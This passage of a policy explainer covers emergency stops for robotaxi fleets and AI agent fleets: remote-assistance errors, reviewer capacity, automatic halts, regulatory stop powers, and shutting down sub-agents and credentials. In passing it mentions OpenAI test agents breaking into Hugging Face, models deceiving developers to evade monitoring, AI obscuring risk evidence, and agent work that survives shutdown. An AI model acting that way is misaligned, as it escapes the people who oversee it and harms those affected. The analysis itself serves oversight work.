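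Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a more general safeguard in its reply to Markey. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available when the staff are under strain. This works even if Zoox doesn't know whether darkness, flooding or fireworks is causing the requests for help, but the company has to act early, while most of the cars can still reach a depot on their own.

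### A wrong answer in Austin

A person who answers promptly can still be wrong. On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

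A robotaxi's software asked remote assistance whether it had encountered a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. The board has not said how long the agent took, but the answer came before the bus had finished loading.

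The board's case, HWY26FH007, weakens two common assurances. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car stopped correctly and then followed advice to do the wrong thing. The agent was in Michigan, although critics of Waymo's overseas staff might expect an American worker to know about school buses. The agent may have had a poor view or simply made a mistake. Until the board finishes its investigation, the case is evidence that such errors happen, but it doesn't show how often.

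Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025 because its cars kept passing school buses. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours and that Waymo refused. Stopping for a few hours a day would have protected the children without relying on anyone's response. Koopman suggested that people outside the company should have some part in these decisions.

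### How much an agent fleet does while people respond

A robotaxi can travel 2.8 metres while a message crosses a network, and an AI agent can likewise keep acting during that delay. If an operator runs 1,000 instances and each takes one action every five seconds, together they take 200 actions a second. That pace is an assumption, and real agents may be much faster or slower.

| Delay | Actions by 1,000 instances |
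|---|---|
| 250 milliseconds, Waymo's network delay from abroad | 50 |
| 30 seconds, California's limit for answering an emergency call | 6,000 |
| 53 minutes, the longest reported hold during the blackout | 636,000 |
| Four days, the time OpenAI took to trace the July intrusion to its own agents | About 69 million |

Most of these actions would normally be harmless, such as opening a file or reading a web page. But if a shared fault makes one action in a hundred harmful, the fleet takes 60 harmful actions in the time California allows for answering the phone, and more than 6,000 during the 53-minute hold.

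An operator can avoid this by making agents wait for approval before they act. Reid and colleagues describe such checkpoints, but they also list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern safety researchers. This happens when agents send requests faster than people can deal with them, as the cars in San Francisco did.

The number of reviewers an operator needs is the number of instances times the seconds per review, divided by the seconds between an instance's actions that need approval. If 1,000 instances each take an action every five seconds and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each action, the operator needs 1,000 × 10 ÷ 5, or 2,000 reviewers. That is two per instance, so it would be cheaper to have people do the work themselves.

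If only one action in a thousand needs approval, for example because it spends money or deletes data, two reviewers can just keep up and three have some slack. But if a popular payment site changes its checkout page and all 1,000 instances ask for help at once, three reviewers need about 56 minutes at ten seconds per request. As in the blackout, staffing that is adequate for an average day is too small when so many requests arrive together.

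Waiting does less harm here than it did in San Francisco, because an agent waiting for approval doesn't block an ambulance. A customer may have to wait an hour for an order. The greater danger is that reviewers will rush. If the three of them had to clear the same queue in five minutes, they would have less than a second for each request and would approve actions without reading them.

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, as the agent in Michigan did when answering a yes-or-no question about a school bus. If one action in a thousand needs approval, the fleet of 1,000 sends about 17,000 requests a day. If reviewers get 1% of them wrong, they make more than 170 wrong decisions a day.

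### Automatic halts and human ones

An automatic halt removes most of the delay. The operator sets a condition in advance, such as a spending limit or a jump in failed payments, and software pauses the agents when that condition is met. People can investigate while the agents are paused.

The main drawback of automatic halts is false alarms. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *D* the damage prevented by halting immediately instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the loss from halting for no reason. An automatic halt is worthwhile on average when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*.

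Suppose a fault makes each action by the 1,000 instances cost a customer one dollar, and a person needs five minutes to respond. The agents take 60,000 actions in that time, so *D* is $60,000. If pausing a healthy fleet while someone checks it costs $2,000 in lost work, the automatic halt saves money on average as long as more than one alarm in 31 is real. These amounts are invented, but they illustrate why an operator can tolerate many false alarms when agents act fast and a pause is cheap.

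Robotaxis differ because stopping hundreds of healthy cars in the street would be very disruptive, as the failure in Wuhan suggests. An automatic response for cars should therefore start with something milder, such as refusing new bookings, and let people decide whether to clear the roads. If Waymo's software had stopped taking bookings when the requests surged at 5 p.m., the company would have gained most of an hour. Its new alert still leaves that decision to staff.

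Halting agents also calls for caution in some kinds of work. A hospital that relies on agents to pass on test results may suffer more from a false alarm that halts them than from a few wrong messages. Someone who learns what triggers the halt could set it off on purpose.

Automatic halts also catch only what their designers thought to measure. A limit on the value of a single gift might have stopped the office vending machine agent that gave away a PlayStation 5, but a limit on the number of transactions would not have, and no simple number separates a generous discount from a foolish one. A person reading the sales once a day would have spotted the problem soon enough, because the losses built up over weeks.

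It is therefore reasonable for software to pause agents when harm can build up within seconds and a simple measurement can detect it, and for people to judge cases where the harm is slower or depends on context. Agents should also need human approval for the few actions that are irreversible.

An operator can keep its reviewers from being overloaded by limiting the number of agents, much as Zoox limits its cars. Three reviewers who spend ten seconds on each request can handle 18 requests a minute. If each agent takes 12 actions a minute and one action in a thousand needs approval, they can supervise 1,500 agents. If a fault raises the share to one in a hundred, they can supervise only 150, and the software should pause the rest before a queue forms.

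## What a regulator can do without the operator's help

An operator with plenty of staff and good automatic halts may still keep its fleet running because it thinks the danger is small or the lost business too costly. A regulator that disagrees has to learn of the problem, get evidence, issue an order and make sure someone carries it out. The California DMV can issue the order alone, but it depends on the operator for most of the other steps.

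### Finding out about a problem

Until 2026, companies in commercial service did not have to report stalled robotaxis to the DMV, and the California State Assembly found that the department knew of them only from social media and news reports. Companies also don't have to answer a senator's letter. Senator Markey asked seven of them how often their remote staff step in, and all seven declined to say. His office announced in March that he had urged NHTSA to investigate (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026).

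The DMV's 2026 rules narrow the gap by requiring operators to report every immobilised car each quarter, meaning any car that someone had to retrieve or drive away. For each car, the operator must give the road's speed limit, how many minutes the car stood there and what the operator tried before a person took over. It must also say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on railway tracks. An operator with no immobilised cars must report that too, so the DMV can tell when a report is missing.

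The DMV can now compare operators and look for places where cars keep stalling. It can also check the reports against videos and complaints from the public. A company that hides a stall risks its permit. But the reports arrive too late to help with an emergency. The first full quarter under the rules ran from July to September 2026, so a car that blocked a fire station on July 1 might not have been reported until September 30.

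Police notices are faster, but those issued at a traffic stop reach the DMV through the company. An officer who stops an empty robotaxi leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company employee at the scene. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receipt, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the car's driving endangered people. The rules don't define when a company "receives" a notice left in an empty car.

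If an officer sees a violation but doesn't stop the car, the officer must send the notice to both the DMV and the company within 72 hours. The State Assembly's paper is therefore wrong to say that police don't have to give the DMV a copy. That is still a valid concern for traffic stops, where the paper found no clear way for police to check that a company had passed a notice on. The paper also points out that the notices carry no set penalty. Officers could copy the DMV in every case, which would take little effort and mean the department no longer had to rely on the company.

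### Getting the evidence

A regulator can depend heavily on a company's cooperation. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had frozen at junctions and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

On October 2, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The best record of the crash was the car's own video, which Cruise held. Critics accused Cruise of pausing the video before the dragging when it showed it to regulators, but Cruise maintained that it had shown them all of it. Whether regulators saw the dragging mattered because a car that drives on with a person underneath it is plainly dangerous, while one that stops after a collision it could hardly have avoided may need no new restrictions.

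The State Assembly's paper says in one place that the DMV revoked Cruise's permit and in another that the DMV suspended it. The DMV suspended it with immediate effect on October 24, 2023, and the suspension covered both commercial service and driverless testing. The distinction would matter little under the 2026 rules, because the DMV must lift either a suspension or a revocation once the company satisfies the DMV that the problem is solved.

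The DMV can now formally demand evidence by sending a company a "preliminary information notice" that asks for video, the software version and a list of all similar incidents. A credible report on a public platform is enough to justify a notice, so a bystander's video can start an official inquiry. The company must make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time, and the DMV can set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard.

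The penalties give a company with something to hide a reason to stay silent. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information, but it must normally give 30 days' notice if the company doesn't answer, unless it can show an imminent hazard without the missing evidence.

Operators must also fit each car with a recorder that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and keep that data for three years. That minimum would not have covered the worst part of the Cruise crash, the dragging, which came after the impact. The DMV can ask for later footage, but the recorder rule does not require the company to have any. Extending the period to a few minutes after a collision would be sensible.

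### Issuing and enforcing the order

The DMV can issue an order without anyone's agreement, and it has a lot of discretion. It can revoke a permit if a fleet poses an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, as Inside Global Tech points out. But if the company requests a hearing on an order that requires 30 days' notice, and the DMV hasn't decided by the order's start date, it must postpone the order.

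The order goes to the company, which then has to stop its own cars. The DMV has no connection to the cars, so it can't take them off the road itself. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, Waymo had to keep them off.

If a company refused to obey, the DMV would already have used its strongest threat, the loss of the permit. The CPUC could withdraw permission to carry paying passengers, and the state could ask a court to intervene. Fines would probably matter less. The $10,000 local penalty that applies from 2028 covers only cars that obstruct emergency responders, and Waymo's California service takes in that much in about 14 minutes, assuming $20 a ride.

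As a last resort, police can stop the cars and have them towed. This works for a few stranded vehicles but is a poor way to stop a fleet. If a city had 50 tow trucks and each needed an hour per car, removing 800 robotaxis would take 16 hours, and police would first have to stop the moving cars.

California has not had to stop a robotaxi fleet without the operator's help. Neither Pony.ai nor Cruise is known to have defied the DMV after losing its permit, and Waymo is not known to have done so since the freeway order. A robotaxi company has good reason to obey because it has depots, staff and customers in the state and usually wants to keep doing business there. But its willingness to obey doesn't help the regulator if it can't stop its cars. If a fleet has lost its connection, as Apollo Go's in Wuhan probably had, an order to the company will not move the cars.

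### Existing powers over AI agents

An American regulator of AI agents has even less power, because agent operators need no permit that it could revoke. Perez describes two state laws that do require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 requires a report within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require one within 72 hours from January 1, 2027. Both shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. But neither law gives the office that receives the report power to stop the model.

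Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. The survey excludes vehicle codes, so it doesn't count the robotaxi rules.

| Law | Who can require or make a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers must suspend use; public authorities can require withdrawal or recall | A risk or a breach of the rules |
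| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | After an investigation finds a breach |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must respond; state agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
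| China, 2023 generative AI measures | Regulators can suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a problem, or the case is serious |
| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop a service; regulators can order a stop | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a problem |
| California AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has removed the system's ability to label AI content |

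Only the European law, the Vietnamese law and the older of the two Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The others mostly provide for ending a service or a customer's right to use it. Even the Korean shutdown power may be hard to use in an emergency, because the law doesn't designate one agency to prepare for it, and the company can refuse if it has good cause.

Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for stopping one already in use. OpenAI applied its framework in August 2026, when it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. OpenAI itself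 set the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response.

### Stopping and suspending under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the most immediate stop powers to private parties. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. No public authority can press that button or order a deployer's staff to press it. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk.

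Neither duty applies yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, most agents won't automatically count as high-risk. A system qualifies if it is part of certain regulated products or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that decides university admissions would probably qualify, but the one that ran the office vending machine would not.

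Public authorities can also act through market regulation, though more slowly. If a high-risk system breaks the rules, a national authority can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. A recall can include disabling the system. If the company doesn't comply, the authority must impose restrictions itself. That timetable may suit a biased recruitment tool, but an agent could empty bank accounts long before the deadline.

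The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which most agents run on. Under Article 93(1)(c), it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the EU power most relevant to a whole fleet of agents, because withdrawing the model would eventually stop every instance that depends on the provider's servers. But the provider still has to carry out the withdrawal.

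### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers of the most powerful AI systems to slow, suspend or shut them down, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), these developers would have to maintain the ability to carry out such orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

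According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a company only if the computing power to train the system cost more than $100 million. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, such as a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) describes this as a risky action by the model that its developer did not intend.

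Orders under the bill would go to the company, as California's robotaxi orders do. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so defying an emergency order would cost its owner far more than the system earned. But the owner of a system that earned $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, could pay the penalty for some time and still make money.

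A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company could then take the case to a federal appeals court. Perez says the bill is the only American proposal that would require companies to preserve a model and its activity data when they stop it, which would help investigators.

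The bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The July intrusion began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A court might decide that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, but the model would still have been unreleased. This is a serious gap because companies run their newest models internally before releasing them.

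In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, when he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

### Going around the operator

A regulator that wanted to stop an agent without its operator would have to act on something else the agent needs. Perez lists six places where someone could halt one:

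- the model's output
- the agent's connections to its tools
- the server that runs the harness
- the servers that run the model
- the processors inside them
- the electricity supply.

Several companies may control these, and no law in force covers the servers, the processors or the electricity.

Perez proposes a law that would let the responsible agency order cloud companies and others that supply agents with computing power or connections to interrupt specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to identify the activity, give reasons and set conditions for restarting it. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and anyone affected could get a prompt review.

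Involving companies other than the developer has some precedent. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to maintain a shutdown capability in certain circumstances. Amazon's cloud business also had to help when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, though the request came from Anthropic. Under Perez's proposal, the government could have approached Amazon directly.

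A cloud company would then act like a tow truck that can remove a whole fleet at once. This works only if the cloud company is independent of the operator. Google develops models and runs them in its own data centres, so an order to its cloud business would be an order to the same company. Agents can also depend on several clouds. If one company hosts the harness and another hosts the model, shutting down the harness leaves the model available to everyone else, and shutting down the model may leave earlier instructions running.

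A more radical proposal is to build processors that work only while the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. The regulator could then stop an uncooperative operator by not renewing the authorisation. It would need no one's help at that point, but the operator would have to be using such processors already, and the regulator would still need to know when to let the authorisation lapse.

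### Evidence from inside the laboratory

Better stop powers would be of limited use to a regulator that learned of every danger from the company responsible. The EU AI Act requires deployers to inform the provider of serious incidents first. Perez suggests that they inform the authority at the same time. He would also give deployers access to the provider's test records and require the authority to make a reasoned decision by a deadline when a deployer produces credible evidence of danger. A bank whose agents are making strange payments may notice the fault before the model's provider does, but at present it can stop only its own use.

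Evaluators inside the laboratories could see much more. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside leading AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish what they find. Anthropic committed to the idea and OpenAI followed, but Perez points out that these arrangements are voluntary and rest on contracts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for legislation that would require evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training.

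An evaluator with an employee's access would not have to rely on the company to choose which video to show. During the July intrusion, such a person might have connected reports of an attack on Hugging Face with a test then running at OpenAI, although OpenAI's own staff took four days to do so. But an evaluator can't halt anything without further powers. Blocking a training run wouldn't stop agents already at work, so Amodei's proposal complements an emergency stop power but can't replace it.

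An evaluator's right to publish its findings may matter most, because a regulator can ignore a confidential warning for months but would find a public one harder to ignore. Publishing a security flaw could let others exploit it, so the evaluator needs a way to alert the authorities privately first.

### The risks of an independent stop power

A government could abuse the power to cut off an AI company's servers, for example to punish a firm that had criticised it. This worry is reasonable after June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic's models offline without disclosing a specific national security finding. But that episode also showed that officials can already force a shutdown through export law. A dedicated law with published reasons, expiry dates and quick review would protect companies better, provided officials had to use it instead of another statute. Perez found that the AI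 Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

A stop mechanism also creates a security risk, because an attacker who could send false commands could shut down a competitor's service or a country's payment systems. California requires robotaxi companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting false control commands. Perez argues that whoever receives a stop command for AI agents should check who sent it and whether they have the authority to do so. The agent should not be able to decide whether the command is valid or to disable the mechanism.

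The danger depends heavily on how the regulator delivers its order. If the regulator sends a written order to staff at a cloud company, an attacker can do little except forge a letter, which a phone call can expose. A switch in a government office that acts directly on the servers would be a much more attractive target. Requiring processors to get regular authorisation would add the risk of a common-cause failure, because every processor that relied on the authorisation service could stop at once if the service broke down.

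A genuine shutdown order can still be a mistake. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that shutdown orders would disrupt businesses that depend on the models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary, when writing the rules on shutdown measures, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the technology.

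Perez would also make hospitals, banks and utilities keep enough capacity to provide a minimum service, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, without AI. This would be expensive, but it would protect the public from accidental failures as well as mistaken shutdown orders. It would also make regulators more willing to act, because an official who believes a shutdown will close hospitals will wait until they are nearly certain it is needed, and by then the harm may have happened.

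The hardest objection to answer is that the operator knows more about its agents than anyone else who could shut them down. A cloud company can see who rents a server and how busy the server is, but usually not what the agents on it are doing, so it may have to shut down many harmless instances to stop a few dangerous ones. Cutting the power can also corrupt records that investigators need, while an operator can save each agent's work and halt it between actions.

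But an operator that knows more than the regulator may not share what it knows, as the dispute over Cruise's video shows. It may also overestimate what it knows. Anthropic's safety policy, which Perez quotes, warns that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be able to obscure evidence. A company could then, in good faith, mistakenly assure a regulator that its agents were safe.

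The regulator should therefore normally begin by ordering the operator to stop its agents, with a short deadline, and turn to the cloud company only if the operator refuses, fails or can't be reached. Anthropic took less than five hours to carry out the written order of June 12, so a deadline of a few hours is realistic for a model on a company's own servers. An emergency might justify a shorter one. The operator would have a strong reason to comply, because it could stop its agents far more cleanly than a cloud company could.

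For that threat to be credible, the regulator needs to know in advance which companies host the harness and the model, whom to call at each, and what other services a shutdown would interrupt. Perez proposes that all the parties needed to stop an agent agree on an interruption plan before it goes into service. Without one, officials could spend the first hours of an emergency finding out whose servers the agents were using.

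## Confirming the stop and deciding on a restart

After a stop order goes out, someone has to check that everything has stopped. Waymo suspended its ride service during the San Francisco blackout, which kept new passengers out of the cars but did not move the cars already standing in junctions.

### Accounting for every car

An operator can confirm a stop by sorting its cars into groups (in depots, in parking spaces, standing in traffic, still driving) and checking that the groups add up to the whole fleet. Suppose 800 cars are on the road when the order goes out. An hour later, 700 report from depots, 60 from parking spaces and 25 from traffic lanes. The other 15 have not reported. They need the most attention, because a car that has lost its connection can't receive the order or send its location. Staff should assume each is blocking a road near its last known position until somebody finds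 it.

A location report doesn't show that a car is in front of a fire engine or that its passenger is afraid to get out. In Wuhan, one passenger's app still showed an active ride while his car was stopped on an elevated road. The operator therefore has to speak to the people in each occupied car, and police need a way to tell the operator about cars that its records have missed.

Then crews have to retrieve the cars that can't drive away. After the blackout, Waymo's cars needed about 62 retrievals. If five crews had each spent half an hour on every car, the last car would have waited more than six hours. Crews should therefore start with cars that block emergency responders or hold passengers in moving traffic. California's quarterly reports on stranded cars come too late to help an officer waiting for a junction to clear.

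### What an agent leaves running

A stopped AI agent does not need towing, as a robotaxi might, but it is harder to confirm that the agent has stopped. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a background program runs the agents' sessions, so they continue after the user disconnects. This is convenient for overnight work, but it means that closing the window on a misbehaving agent does not stop it. Messages to an inactive agent wait in a queue until it becomes active again.

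Stopping the agent itself may not stop its work either. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), by a researcher at Australia's national science agency, lists several ways this can happen. The paper concerns agents under test, but the list applies equally to agents in service. The agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled an action for later or launched a program that runs separately. Its saved instructions may set off new work after it has stopped. A program may even start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers the task. An operator could build such a program for a good reason, such as having a backup take over after a crash.

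Credentials can also outlast the agent. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that an agent may have unfinished tool calls when it ends, or may have passed access tokens (credentials that let software act in someone's name) to others. Reid and colleagues recommend that withdrawing a permission should interrupt agents in the middle of a task, because a system that checks permissions only at the start would let them finish.

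An operator cannot undo everything an agent has done. A supplier may agree to cancel an order, but nobody can take back a private file that a stranger has already read. Lu sees this as another reason to keep an agent under test inside its test environment. The operator can still list the agent's effects on the outside world and warn the people affected, but only if it kept good records.

### Reaching the sub-agents

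Reid and colleagues call sub-agents orphaned instances if they keep running after an operator stops the agent that coordinates them. Their main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which the coordinating agent signals the sub-agents it started to stop. The signal must also reach any sub-agents that those sub-agents started.

This can fail because a coordinating agent that has crashed sends no signal, and one that is misbehaving may not send it reliably. It is safer for the harness to stop every agent in the chain directly, as in Lu's design. There, the surrounding system keeps a record, which the agents can't alter, of all the work each agent starts or delegates and the permissions involved. A shutdown controller uses this record to find and cancel all related work. If the record has gaps, the operator may have to stop unrelated work as well.

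A time limit catches what the record misses. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), every permission carries an expiry time, and a permission that an agent passes on can't last longer than its own:

expiry of the sub-agent's permission ≤ expiry of the parent's permission

If a purchasing agent may use a payment card until 5 p.m., its sub-agent's access can end at 3 p.m. but not at 6. Even if everyone forgets about the sub-agent, it can't use the card after 5. Shortening the limit leaves less time for harm but interrupts legitimate work.

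Capping the number of sub-agents keeps a shutdown manageable. If one agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and this continues for ten rounds, the total passes 88,000 agents. The system of research agents described in *ArcticSwarm* (2026) allows 16 sub-agents over the life of a task, and limits the coordinating agent to 1,200 turns and each sub-agent to 200. Reid and colleagues suggest capping how many sub-agents run at once. That protects the servers, but it lets an agent replace each finished sub-agent with a new one indefinitely, so a lifetime cap protects better against work that never ends.

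### A purchasing agent, step by step

Suppose an office's purchasing agent has started ordering the wrong goods. It has three sub-agents, which compare prices, write to suppliers and place orders, and it has scheduled a $4,000 bank transfer for 6 p.m. The office and the operator could stop it in this order:

1. Block new work, so that the harness refuses to start more sub-agents or schedule more tasks.
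2. Cancel the transfer with the bank, and disable anything else that would run later or start when the agent goes silent.
3. Stop the purchasing agent and all three sub-agents, using the harness's record of what is running.
4. Cancel the payment card, the supplier passwords and any tokens that the sub-agents hold.
5. Check the result independently: look for running programs and queued messages, test whether the old credentials still work, and ask the bank about the transfer.
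6. List the orders and emails that have already gone out, and contact the suppliers.
7. Save a copy of the records, then remove any faulty instructions that a restarted agent would read.

The transfer comes early because the bank may already have accepted it, in which case withdrawing the agent's access would not cancel it. If the agent is spending money at that moment, the office should freeze the card first. Lu similarly advises that checks should follow an urgent stop and never delay it.

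The software that carried out the stop should not be the only check on whether the stop worked. Lu proposes a separate verifier and observes that its job can be much easier than the agent's, since it can detect that a program is still running without having to interpret the purchase. But the verifier confirms only what it checks, so if the agent had opened a second account with a supplier, testing the known passwords would not reveal it.

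### Waymo's freeway service in 2026

Once a fleet has stopped, someone has to decide when it may run again. Waymo's freeway service is a useful case because the fault recurred after the company stopped the service and restarted it. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The cars had trouble with road works, although engineers had long expected freeways to be easier than city streets because they have no jaywalkers or left turns across traffic.

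On April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones six times. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. This account comes from Waymo's own filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told The Washington Times (2026) that his car "started freaking out" as it approached the lane merge. Waymo found that its software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

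On June 8, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles with fifth-generation equipment that could use freeways without a driver. (A separate recall of about 3,800 cars in May concerned flooded roads.) Waymo owns the cars, so it carried out the recall by updating their software. According to the version of the report that NHTSA received on July 2, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also took steps to keep cars away from planned construction zones and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one.

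The updates began on June 16, and freeway driving started to resume on June 25. News reports put the return about a month later. Holt (2026) wrote *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* on July 29, and Sataua dates the gradual return to late July. Both dates could be right if the cars first drove without paying passengers, but the recall report doesn't record who was aboard.

The fault came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) draws on a later recall report that lists at least eight entries into closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 to slow all the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it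 down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on November 11, ending driverless passenger trips and driverless testing on California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman, who said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. He added that this happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18.

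The public learned of the order only on November 17. That day, Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Two more recalls followed on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles and dealing with closed freeway lanes and cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The freeway recall had no final fix yet (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). As of November 30, the cars were still off the freeways and the DMV had given no timeline for their return (Planetizen, 2026, *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?*).

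According to Wilkins, Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and three cars entered a coned-off lane a few days later. Potter dates the Route 101 incident, which also involved three cars, to November 5, the day before the update. Either there were two such incidents in about a week, or one of the dates is wrong. KQED's November 17 report places the Route 101 incident in the previous week, which would fit the later date. If any of these cars had the new software, the update failed within days.

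### Why the fault came back

Neither version of the June recall report contains a test result. The June 17 version describes the remedy in a sentence, and the July version lists the changes, but neither gives the number of closures Waymo tested the new software on or how often it failed. Waymo may have tested it thoroughly and shown regulators the results in private, but nobody outside could tell from the reports whether the cars were ready. The only decisions recorded in the reports are those of Waymo's own committees.

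Waymo may also have defined the fault too narrowly. In April its cars drove past signs on closed ramps, and the company improved their response to closures. In May the cars entered closed lanes by driving between cones from the next lane, and the company changed how the software recognised construction zones and weighed them against other hazards. Each repair addressed the way the cars had just got in. A car in a closed lane endangers road workers however it got there, so the repair needed to keep cars out by any route.

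The fleet also changed. The June recall covered only cars with fifth-generation equipment, while the autumn incidents involved both fifth- and sixth-generation cars. Lu's rule that agents need new checks after a configuration change would be sensible for cars too. But the new equipment can't fully explain the incidents, because the older cars also entered closed lanes.

The most serious failure was probably that nothing stopped the service when the fault reappeared. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In the autumn, its cars entered closed lanes at least eight times over five weeks, and there is no report that Waymo paused its freeway service before the state acted. No test can rule out every repeat, so a company needs to decide before restarting a service what would make it stop again.

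### What Waymo's injury statistics can show

Waymo's best argument is its overall record. Sataua reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers had in similar conditions. It also counted 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that the cars and their software keep changing, so many of those miles were driven by a system that no longer exists.

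Even if the figures apply perfectly to today's cars, they can't settle whether the cars are safe around freeway works, because such places make up a tiny share of the miles. Suppose one mile in 10,000 is in a freeway construction zone, and human drivers have the same injury rate everywhere. If Waymo's cars were 100 times as dangerous as people in those zones and 82% safer everywhere else, their overall injury rate relative to humans would be:

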